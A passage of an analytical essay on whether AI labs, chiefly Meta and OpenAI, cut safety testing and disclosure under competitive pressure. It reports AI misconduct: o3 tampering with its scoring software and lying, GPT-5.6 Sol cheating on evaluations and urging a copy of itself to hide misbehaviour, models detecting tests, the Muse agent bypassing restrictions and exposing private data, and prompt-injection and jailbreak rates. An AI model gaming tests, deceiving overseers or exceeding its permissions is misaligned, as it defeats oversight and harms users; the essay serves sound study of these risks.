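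In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from the new division, mostly in research, infrastructure and product work, but spared Wang's group of recent hires. Wang told staff that smaller teams would need fewer conversations to make a decision. That could leave fewer chances for someone to object, though cutting a bloated organisation does not necessarily weaken its testing. LeCun's plan to leave became public the next month. Olson (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg Picks Groupthink Over AI Godfather*, called Meta "a company desperate to catch up with the herd".

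Meta also stopped giving away its best models. Zuckerberg had written in July 2025 that the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. Meta kept the weights private when it released Muse Spark, the new division's first model, in April 2026, and did the same in October with Muse Wonder Full, according to Diario TI's *Meta lanza Muse Wonder y limita Wonder Full a dos planes*. It still released an open model that month, according to Business Today's *Meta launches Muse Spark Open model to run on Mac Studio*.

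Whatever Meta's motive, keeping its best models' weights private probably made the models safer. Anyone with a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the developer can't withdraw or repair a copy on someone else's computer. Meta also had a commercial reason to keep the weights private while it was trying to catch up, because DeepSeek and other rivals could learn from anything it gave away.

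### Chatbots and risk reviews

More direct evidence that competition loosened Meta's safeguards comes from its consumer chatbots. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Zuckerberg had been unhappy with managers for making the bots too cautious, and that the company then relaxed its limits, allowing some sexual role-play. Employees recalled him saying that he had missed out on Snapchat and TikTok and would not miss out on this. Staff had warned that the bots would engage in sexual role-play with children. Meta denied that Zuckerberg had resisted safeguards and called the Journal's tests of the bots manipulative.

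If the employees are right, Meta's chief executive feared losing a market and had the company weaken an existing protection. That would be corner-cutting, and the clearest support for the laggard hypothesis in Meta's record. But that market was for chatbot companions, and a lab could lead it with a mediocre model.

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of Meta's internal rules for chatbot behaviour, which ran to more than 200 pages. The rules allowed a bot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called those examples erroneous and removed them after Reuters asked about them. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules. The company had evidently reviewed them and reached a terrible conclusion, so haste alone is a poor explanation for the failure.

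NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its product risk reviews. Until then, human reviewers had assessed most changes to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp for dangers such as privacy violations and harm to children. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision. Meta said it would automate only low-risk decisions and keep people for new or complicated ones, but internal documents showed it was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety. In October, Business Insider reported that Meta was laying off staff in its risk organisation as it automated their work.

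The plan clearly replaced a step Meta had previously taken, and it would let Meta release products sooner. It is harder to blame the plan on the race to build better models, because most of the affected products were social media features, where Meta led the market, and any large company might want to save money on reviewers. Automated reviews might also be more consistent, although a questionnaire depends on product teams recognising and admitting the risks of their own work.

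After Meta launched its AI app in April 2025, users published medical, legal and financial conversations in a public feed, apparently without realising it. City AM's *Inside the privacy risks of Meta's new AI app* reports Meta's defence that sharing took four steps and was always the user's choice. The feed was public by design, so more testing for technical faults would not necessarily have prevented these disclosures.

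### Safety documents from Llama to Muse

Meta's safety reporting became less detailed with Llama 4 and then much more detailed afterwards. With Llama 3.1 in 2024, Meta published a long paper that described two experiments on whether the model would help attackers. In one, 62 employees attempted hacking challenges without the model and then with it. In the other, small teams wrote fictitious plans for chemical and biological attacks. Llama 4 came with a model card that briefly covered the same dangers, but no comparable paper.

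| Release | Meta's position | Main safety documents |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, July 2024 | Close to the leaders | Paper with experiments on help to attackers |
| Llama 4, April 2025 | Well behind | Model card |
| Muse Spark, 8 April 2026 | About three months behind | Report of over 150 pages, dated 28 April |
| Muse Spark 1.1, July 2026 | Behind | Report of over 100 pages, dated 9 July |
| Muse Wonder, 12 October 2026 | Just behind Anthropic on one index | Model card, with a full report promised "soon" |

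The first three rows fit the laggard hypothesis, since Meta disclosed least when it was furthest behind and more as it recovered. But Muse Spark also came from new managers, and California's law on safety disclosure, in force since January, would have affected Meta whatever its position in the race. Meta had not welcomed all such rules. In July 2025 it refused to sign the EU code of practice that Google accepted.

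Meta published a new version of its safety framework on the day it released Muse Spark, so outsiders had no chance to criticise the rules before Meta applied them. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes the new version as "significantly updated and more rigorous". The full report is dated 20 days after the release, a delay almost as long as Google's with the Gemini 2.5 Pro card, though Meta did summarise its testing at launch.

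Meta was frank about some of the model's weaknesses in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*. It rated the model "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards, and "moderate or lower" with them. With safeguards on, Muse Spark refused 98% of dangerous biology requests in one test, compared with 75% for GPT-5.4 and 59% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It was much worse at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads. Meta argued that this mattered little for now, because the model could not yet act through a user's other apps.

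Three months later it could, and Meta had reduced most of these weaknesses. The following results, from Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), are the percentages of trials in which each model behaved badly.

| Test | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeying hidden instructions (AgentDojo) | 11.9 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Obeying hidden instructions (outside testers) | 6.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
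| Giving in to persistent attempts to defeat refusals | 25.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Harmful acts in staged workplace conflicts | 47.7 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Meta made these large improvements while it was still behind, which a lab that cared only about catching up would have had little reason to do. The improvements also had commercial value, because customers will not trust an agent that obeys strangers. Meta ran most of the tests itself. Apollo Research, an outside tester, had found that Muse Spark recognised it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had examined. Meta found that this had changed the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities. Version 1.1 scored 55 on a test of how well a model understands its own situation, up from 29. If it can more easily tell a test from real use, its better results are harder to trust.

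Even some of the outside help had a connection to Meta. The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model* describes tests that Meta ran on Muse Spark before release. The university's researchers had developed the tests with Scale AI, of which Meta owned almost half.

Muse Wonder is the best test so far of what Meta does near the front of the race. Artificial Analysis gave the stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, 56 points, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 on 58, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models*. Meta published a model card, summarised in Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026), in which it could not rule out high chemical and biological risk without safeguards. But in *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026), Meta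 again left the full report for later. It had done the same when it was three months behind, so catching up did not make its reporting more punctual.

### The agent that Meta held back

Meta's strongest claim to caution is that it delayed Muse, a personal agent that can read a user's email, make payments and book travel. Muse is a product built on Meta's models, though several news reports describe it as a model itself. Vishal Shah, who runs Meta's AI products, said the company put off the release in April 2026 to make the agent more secure. Meta launched it in the United States on 8 September, according to *Mata's New AI Agent Can Access Others Apps To Send Emails*, a Reuters report published by NDTV.

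The test results make Shah's explanation plausible. In April, hidden instructions fooled Muse Spark in about one attempt in nine, which would have been disastrous in an agent with access to people's email and money. By July, they succeeded in fewer than one in a hundred. But the product also kept disconnecting and losing track of tasks, and might have needed the extra months anyway, so safety was probably not the only reason for the delay.

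Zuckerberg mentioned the delay on 15 September, three days after Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down. He wrote that Meta had delayed without asking its rivals to go first, and that each lab could make the same kind of decision for itself. He argued that customers would reject agents that did not do what they asked, and that the consequences of causing harm would make companies careful (ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026)). He was using the delay to argue that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, so he had a reason to make the delay sound as principled as possible.

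Even so, Meta gave up about five months in a new market while it was behind on models, which counts against the laggard hypothesis. The delay turned out to do Meta little harm. Forlini (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* that Muse still went to the top of Apple's app chart and that OpenAI followed with a rival. Meta could not have been sure in April that this would happen.

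The extra months did not remove all the dangers Meta knew about. In the week of the launch, employees testing Muse reported that it had uploaded sensitive information without permission, and that one agent had bypassed its restrictions and exposed private photos. Shah said the agent had met Meta's minimum requirements. Whether Meta cut corners depends on what those requirements were and whether it had changed them to meet the launch date.

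Problems continued after the launch. *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times, found more than two dozen internal posts about unwanted behaviour by the agent. One employee, who had never discussed banking with the agent, received two bank balances in a message about fishing weather. Meta said that many such messages contained invented details, not other people's data, but Reuters could not establish which they contained. In tests, Muse also read messages from Signal, an encrypted messaging service, through its permission to see notifications on an Android phone. Meta called the cases isolated and said that users grant every permission explicitly.

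Meta's terms of service hold users responsible for what the agent does. This is in tension with Zuckerberg's argument that the cost of causing harm will keep companies careful, because Meta has tried to pass some of that cost to its users.

### A trailing lab or an old habit?

Meta mishandled private data long before it fell behind in AI. In 2019, when Facebook dominated social networking, it agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty after US regulators accused it of breaking an earlier promise about privacy. Since Meta behaved this way while leading its market, pressure from rivals isn't needed to explain why its agent interprets a permission so broadly. The public feed in the AI app and the automated reviews also look more like old habits than effects of the AI race.

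The AI race explains the timing of Meta's carelessness better than a permanent habit does. Meta published its thinnest safety documents when Llama was struggling, and Zuckerberg reportedly wanted looser restrictions on chatbots because he feared missing another new market. A permanent habit could explain why Meta was careless in general, but not why its model testing and disclosure improved so much between 2025 and 2026.

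Advertising revenue let Meta spend billions on a new team after a failed model and then hold back a product for five months, though it did not make the company careful in 2025. A start-up might have lost its investors after such a failure. Meta's wealth could also make the next delay harder to justify than the one in April. The company planned to spend $145 billion in 2026, mostly on computing, about twice what it spent the year before, and shareholders want a return on that money.

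They can't force Zuckerberg to hurry or to wait, however, because he controls the votes. Google's founders also hold a majority of their company's votes, but they no longer run it. Zuckerberg reportedly complained about cautious chatbots, and he could overrule anybody who objected. He later took credit for delaying Muse. We can't predict from his control which way he will decide, but it does mean that Meta will act as if it is behind whenever he thinks it is. His memory of Snapchat and TikTok may influence him more than a gap of two points on an index.

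## Did OpenAI test less as its rivals closed in?

OpenAI lost a long lead in February 2024, after GPT-4 had topped the Epoch index for a year. If a thin lead makes a lab careless, we would expect OpenAI to have tested its models less after that.

Newspaper reports suggest that OpenAI did test less, but the figures they give measure different things. They describe about six months of testing for GPT-4, one week for GPT-4o in 2024, and only days for some testers in 2025.

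### Six months, one week, a few days

The six-month figure comes from the Financial Times, which compared GPT-4 with newer models in April 2025. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before its release, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. The blogger miclchen compiled that list with an AI model's help and then spot-checked it. The six months therefore cover the whole testing period rather than the time any one expert had access, which OpenAI did not disclose.

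A long test can find things that a short one misses. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* repeats a source's claim to the Financial Times that testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only after two months of testing.

OpenAI did this testing before GPT-4's year-long lead began, so it wasn't using that lead to spend more time on safety. But it had little reason to hurry, because no competitor had a popular chatbot yet.

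The one-week figure comes from a July 2024 Washington Post report, which the Sun Journal reprinted. The figure covers only the tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with building biological weapons. OpenAI designed these tests after GPT-4 came out, and GPT-4o was the first major model to go through them. Three people told the Post that staff felt pressure to finish in time for a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. They also said the company sent invitations to a launch party before testing began.

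A member of the testing team told the Post that one week was enough. The team had rehearsed beforehand and had booked human testers in several cities. In April, he and OpenAI's leaders had also agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, the company would release an earlier version that the team had already tested. He conceded that the timing was "squeezed" and that the team was rethinking its approach. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners and promised more time in future. The April agreement would not have helped with a danger that took longer than a week to find.

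OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, three months after GPT-4 lost first place and the day before Google's annual developer conference. That timing fits the thin-lead hypothesis. But William Saunders, a research engineer who resigned from OpenAI that February, said he had already noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work to meet shipping dates. If he was right, the rushing began while GPT-4 was still in first place.

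*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) describes an April 2025 Financial Times report in which eight people said that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups just days to evaluate new models. The main example was o3, which OpenAI was about to release.

Summaries of the report differ slightly on OpenAI's motive. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* describes a race to stay ahead of Google, Meta and xAI, which would support the thin-lead hypothesis. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* describes an effort to keep pace with them, which would support the laggard hypothesis. OpenAI was briefly behind Google on the Epoch index at the time.

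The most serious complaint was about how OpenAI tested its models, rather than for how long. OpenAI had committed to testing for misuse with specially trained versions of its models, which can show what a determined attacker might get the models to do. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini gave such a result for GPT-4o but not for any newer model. If the newspaper is right, OpenAI skipped the promised tests on its newer, more capable models, where they mattered most. OpenAI replied that no agreed standard requires such training and that it documents what it does.

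### Is the comparison fair?

OpenAI's main defence was that automation had made testing faster. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Software graded whether o3 refused harmful requests, for example. This saves a lot of time on questions testers already know to ask, but it helps less with discovering surprises like those that took two months to find in GPT-4. Later testers knew about those surprises, though, and could look for them on the first day.

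The answer also depends on when testing is counted as starting. Outside experts had versions of GPT-4o from early March 2024, about ten weeks before the launch, and kept testing until late June. Counted the same way as GPT-4's six months, GPT-4o's testing before launch lasted about ten weeks rather than one, which is still a large cut.

Outside testers' access gives a more consistent record. Most of the figures below come from METR, a nonprofit that tests whether models could act autonomously in dangerous ways. SecureBio tests for biological risks.

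| Model and release | OpenAI's position during testing | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | About to take the lead | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | Leading | METR | 7 days |
| o3, April 2025 | Just behind Google for at least part of it | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Leading | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Leading | METR | Two weeks |
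| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Leading | SecureBio | 8 days |

METR had more time to test o3 than GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI had lost its lead by the time it released o3, so METR's testing time did not fall steadily. The Financial Times was evidently right about only some of o3's testers. OpenAI also gave Apollo Research, the cybersecurity firm Pattern Labs, and government institutes in the United States and Britain access to o3.

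In 5 of 24 attempts at one exercise, METR caught o3 tampering with the software that scored it. Apollo found that the model sometimes lied about what it had done. METR still thought that testing a finished model gives only limited assurance of safety, and that testers should also examine models during development.

That complicates a former OpenAI employee's complaint in the Financial Times report that it is bad practice to test "checkpoints", earlier versions of a model still in training. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Testing checkpoints is useful for catching problems early, but it is a poor substitute for testing the model the public will use.

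They can also make the time available look longer than it was. METR published a diary of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model. It received one checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November, and learned on 11 November that the second was final. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that it should ideally repeat its tests. It sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November, and the model came out on 19 November. About two weeks passed between the first checkpoint and the release, but METR had at most one week for testing after the warning about the bug.

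A week of testing may have been enough in this case. METR estimated that the new model had a 50% chance of completing programming tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours 42 minutes, up from 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. With an improvement that small, it is hard to see what six months of testing would have added.

Small improvements add up, so METR projected the trend six months ahead, to a worst case of about 13 hours by April 2026, and judged whether a model that capable would be dangerous. It concluded that the risk was low unless progress suddenly sped up. One evaluation could therefore cover part of the risk from several later models.

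OpenAI could hardly have tested each of those models for six months. It released GPT-5.2 less than a month after GPT-5.1, then GPT-5.4 in March 2026, GPT-5.5 in April and GPT-5.6 Sol in June. At two weeks per model, eight releases a year would mean 16 weeks of testing, so total testing time per year has fallen much less than testing time per model. But OpenAI chose to release models this often, and competition is the most likely reason.

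Anthropic, the other front-runner, gave testers no more time than OpenAI did. METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week. The UK AI Security Institute had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days with Opus 4.6. Apollo decided against a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Among the models in the table, only GPT-5 clearly got that much time, and only if we count from METR's first access to the day of release.

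### GPT-4.1 and the missing card

On 14 April 2025, three days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model would not get a separate one because it was "not a frontier model". TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) notes that GPT-4.1 beat some of OpenAI's existing models on certain tests, particularly in programming.

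When OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT the following month, *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* quoted a fuller reason, in part that the model introduced no new modalities (kinds of input or output, such as sound) or ways of interacting with it. Researchers had complained that OpenAI was lowering its standards.

OpenAI's omission of a card for GPT-4.1 looks like Google's omission for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same weeks, since each company had chosen the label that excused it from publishing one. OpenAI had the better excuse, because Google's model took first place, while GPT-4.1 was weaker than OpenAI's own o3. OpenAI published a card for o3, with outside test results, two days after releasing GPT-4.1.

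OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 but dated the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) 8 August, 87 days later. That delay was nearly four times as long as Google's with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Releasing GPT-4.1, a less important model, without a card in 2025 was therefore not much of a departure from OpenAI's past practice. OpenAI was behind Google at the time, which fits the laggard hypothesis, but the missing card is weak evidence for it.

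### Code red

Google took first place again with Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. On 1 December Altman declared a "code red". According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), he called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and asked employees to put off other work, including AI agents and advertising. Fortune (2025) quotes him telling staff it was "a critical time for ChatGPT". OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days later and retook the lead.

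OpenAI had started work on GPT-5.2 well before the code red, so it had more than ten days to finish and test the model. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, reports that business customers had been trying GPT-5.2 for "several weeks", so it must have existed before the code red. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer and business products, said the company had worked on the model for many months and that the code red had helped with the release but had not set its date.

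Some employees reportedly asked OpenAI to postpone GPT-5.2 to improve it, according to *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*. If the report is accurate, OpenAI preferred an earlier release to a better product, but this isn't evidence that anyone wanted more time for safety tests.

OpenAI published a system card on the day it released GPT-5.2. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes OpenAI's approach to safety as "largely the same" as for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. METR had evaluated GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but it lists no evaluation of GPT-5.2 in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. That fits the idea that labs test less when they fall behind, but METR also lists no evaluation of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released when it was back in the lead. Other groups may have tested GPT-5.2, as SecureBio tested GPT-5.5.

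The code red was less unusual than it sounded. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company had declared code reds before, when it wanted everyone to focus on one goal. This one was due to last eight weeks. The work Altman is known to have postponed was commercial, and delaying agents may even have reduced risk for a while, given the trouble Meta later had with Muse.

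### Sol and Astra

By 2026, complaints focused less on how much time outside testers had and more on what they could check. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyberattacks, and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute could not properly test the final version of those safeguards, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's account of the fix.

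METR had unusually good access to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in June. It received both the final model and a version without guardrails, along with the model's unedited reasoning (METR, 2026). OpenAI also shared reports of misbehaviour inside the company.

METR still could not measure Sol's capabilities, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of how long a task Sol could complete half the time depended on how METR treated the cheating.

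| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It relied on other test scores and the general trend to conclude that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It also took some comfort in OpenAI having detected and disclosed the bad behaviour. METR was more worried that a future model might learn to hide such behaviour. It said no ordinary test before release could rule this out, so an extra month with Sol would not have solved the problem.

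OpenAI could also legally stop METR from publishing conclusions based on confidential information. METR says it did not change any conclusion after OpenAI's review, but it warns readers not to treat its work as formal oversight.

OpenAI and Anthropic were almost level that June, yet OpenAI gave METR more to examine than it had with o3. That would be surprising if a thin lead made a lab less willing to spend effort on safety.

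In August OpenAI delayed its next model, GPT-6 Astra, because it feared that hackers could use the model to overwhelm defenders, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It released Astra on 3 September, at first to a limited number of organisations. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated "critical" for cybersecurity, and that only a small group of trusted testers would get its most powerful cybersecurity capabilities.

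OpenAI says that its own staff and outsiders tried to defeat Astra's safeguards, and that it checked the model against tricks that had worked in earlier rounds. As of 20 November, METR's list included an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, released that September, but none of Astra.

OpenAI had also taken automation further. It said Astra was the first model it had trained with other models playing a significant role in supervision. Less than a year earlier, it had assured METR that it was not relying on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for critical safety work. Automation is a good answer to complaints about speed only if the automated supervisors are reliable, and OpenAI reported incidents in which Sol tried to make another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

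### Position, money or routine?

The largest drop in testing time, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, came as OpenAI lost its long lead. In the 2013 race model, safety shrinks in proportion to the lead. If testing time did the same, a fall in the lead from a year to the later median of seven weeks would cut six months of testing to about three and a half weeks. METR had nearly that long with GPT-5. The match could easily be luck, since any explanation that predicts a sharp drop would fit about as well.

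Later changes fit the thin-lead hypothesis less well. The time METR had for testing tripled between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, although rivals stayed close. OpenAI may have been shaken by losing its usual lead and then got used to a smaller one. Or it may have given testers more time because it had promised to and was then embarrassed in the Financial Times. GPT-5 was also a bigger release than the models just before and after it, which may explain some of the increase.

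There is less evidence on whether falling behind made OpenAI test less, because it trailed Google for only a few weeks at a time in 2025. During those weeks, it released one model without a system card, another with several outside tests, and a third that METR does not list.

OpenAI already depended on outside money when it spent six months testing GPT-4, so that dependence can't by itself explain the change. But by April 2025 OpenAI was worth $300 billion, and each week of delay cost it more sales than in 2022. Altman's memo was about ChatGPT, whose traffic was reportedly falling, and according to Fortune he has said of competitors that "you just don't let any competitor get oxygen". He seems to have worried more about losing users than about OpenAI's place on an index. But he postponed advertising that was supposed to bring in money, so he did not act like someone desperate for cash.

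Routine explains most of OpenAI's testing record since 2024. Once it was releasing a model every month or two, one to three weeks of outside testing became normal, whether it was slightly ahead or behind. Competition probably created that routine, but we can't tell which kind of competition from Anthropic's similar habits, because both companies were near the front and had grown on investors' money. Google, as part of a rich conglomerate, would be a better comparison, but the only testing time miclchen found for it is "a number of weeks", for Gemini 1.5 Pro in early 2024, when Google was behind.

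## Do other followers cut corners whoever pays for them?

The companies trailing OpenAI and Anthropic get their money from very different sources. Microsoft is a conglomerate, xAI and Mistral are start-ups, and DeepSeek is an offshoot of a hedge fund. If position in the race matters more than the source of funding, all four should treat safety in much the same way.

### Microsoft and Sydney

When Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023, it was one of the richest companies in the world but far behind in search, where Google handled about nine in ten queries. It wasn't behind in AI, because the chatbot ran on the best model available, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, which OpenAI didn't release until March.

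The chatbot soon told a New York Times journalist that he was unhappily married and said it wanted to steal nuclear codes, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Sydney AI Chatbot Offers Alarming, Dark Reply*. It sometimes called itself Sydney, Microsoft's code name for it. Microsoft quickly limited the length of conversations.

Microsoft had already received complaints about similar behaviour. Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, reports that a user in India described the bot's rudeness on a Microsoft forum on 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out. Matsakis (2023), in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*, reports that another user asked Microsoft to remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative on the forum seemed not to know what the users were talking about.

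Mikhail Parakhin, the executive responsible for Bing, said after the launch that there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type", then admitted that his team had missed some cases. Yet The Irish Times' *Microsoft was tuning AI for months to fix disturbing responses* (2023) reports that the company had been working on the problem for months. If both accounts are right, people at Microsoft were fixing a fault that Parakhin didn't know about. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that researchers, policy experts and engineers had studied the potential harms before release.

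Microsoft also seems to have hurried. Sources told The Verge that Microsoft had planned to announce the new Bing in late February, according to TechYes. Microsoft instead announced it the day after Google announced Bard. Announcing it earlier doesn't prove that anyone skipped a test, and Microsoft at first opened the chatbot only to a limited group.

The clearest corner-cutting came earlier, in 2022, when Microsoft tried an early GPT-4 on Bing users in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the trial to the New York Times in 2024. Microsoft first denied his account and then confirmed it. Microsoft can't have been reacting to Bard, which didn't exist yet, but it had trailed Google in search for more than a decade, so the laggard hypothesis could still explain the decision. Habit could also explain it, since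 in 2016 Microsoft had released a chatbot on Twitter that was using racist language within a day.

### xAI after Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, when its money came from Musk and outside investors. Musk called it "the smartest AI in the world", as Scientific American reported. OpenAI still led the Epoch index, but Grok 4 set some benchmark records, according to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, so xAI was much closer to the front than it would be a year later.

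In *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, Nolan (2025) contrasted the missing system card with Musk's long-standing warnings about AI. The day before the launch, an earlier version of Grok had praised Hitler on X. According to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*, Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible" and complained that it had disclosed nothing about tests for dangerous capabilities. Samuel Marks of Anthropic made similar criticisms. KnowTechie points out that OpenAI and Google had also sometimes been slow to publish safety information.

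Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had run such tests but not published the results. xAI published a card on 20 August, 42 days after the release. That was nearly twice Google's delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro but less than half OpenAI's with GPT-4o. In February xAI had published a draft safety framework and promised a revised version within three months, but it broke that promise too and didn't publish one until August.

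The worst harm came from Grok's image generator. Over one 24-hour period in early January 2026, Grok produced about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour on X. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, cites this Bloomberg figure in its twice-yearly *AI Safety Index* (2026). Other researchers estimated that Grok had made three million sexualised images in under two weeks, about 23,000 of them depicting children.

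X first blamed its users. On 15 January it said it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes, but people could still make such images in the separate Grok app and post them on X. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and British and EU regulators opened formal investigations.

Competition is a poor explanation for this scandal. Musk had promoted Grok as a chatbot with fewer restrictions than its rivals, so its permissiveness was partly deliberate. The scandal also began before SpaceX took over xAI, so the new owner can't have caused it.

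xAI's paperwork did improve. It published a card for Grok 4.1 in November 2025, on the day of release. According to the Future of Life Institute, the card covers biology and hacking but doesn't assess whether the model could automate AI research, state a risk level under xAI's framework or say whether anyone outside the company tested the model. The institute was still judging xAI by this card in June 2026, although xAI had released a beta of Grok 4.3 in April. That may mean that xAI had published nothing fuller for its 2026 models, or only that the institute chose an older one.

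### DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai

DeepSeek is funded by a hedge fund, so it has less need than most start-ups to impress investors. Its models have still had weak protections. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried a common technique for defeating refusals on DeepSeek's most secure model. The model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested alongside it. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted by an attacker.

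These results come from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, in which the US commerce secretary declares that "American AI dominates". The officials who oversee CAISI clearly wanted DeepSeek to look bad, but that alone probably doesn't explain a difference of 86 percentage points.

DeepSeek published safety tests of R1 in a September 2025 *Nature* paper, eight months after releasing the model. But the Future of Life Institute found no tests for dangerous capabilities in DeepSeek's documents for V4, released in April 2026, and no safety framework. CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two months.

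*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If being far behind makes Chinese labs careless, they should have become more careful as the gap narrowed.

Two of them behaved very differently in the summer of 2026. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July British and American officials reported in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive hacking tasks. Moonshot published the weights within days, according to Callahan (2026), in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback.’*

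In August Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. It gave access only to selected security partners while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Both companies are Chinese, rely on outside investors and customers, publish their weights and trail the American leaders, so none of these shared traits explains why only one of them waited.

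Z.ai had been less careful two months earlier. It published the weights of GLM-5.2 without a safety framework or any results from safeguard tests, and it told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned no outside testing of GLM-5. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that involved building attacks on real software flaws. It also refused none of the nonprofit SaferAI's hacking or biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The model seems to refuse only when the user states a harmful purpose.

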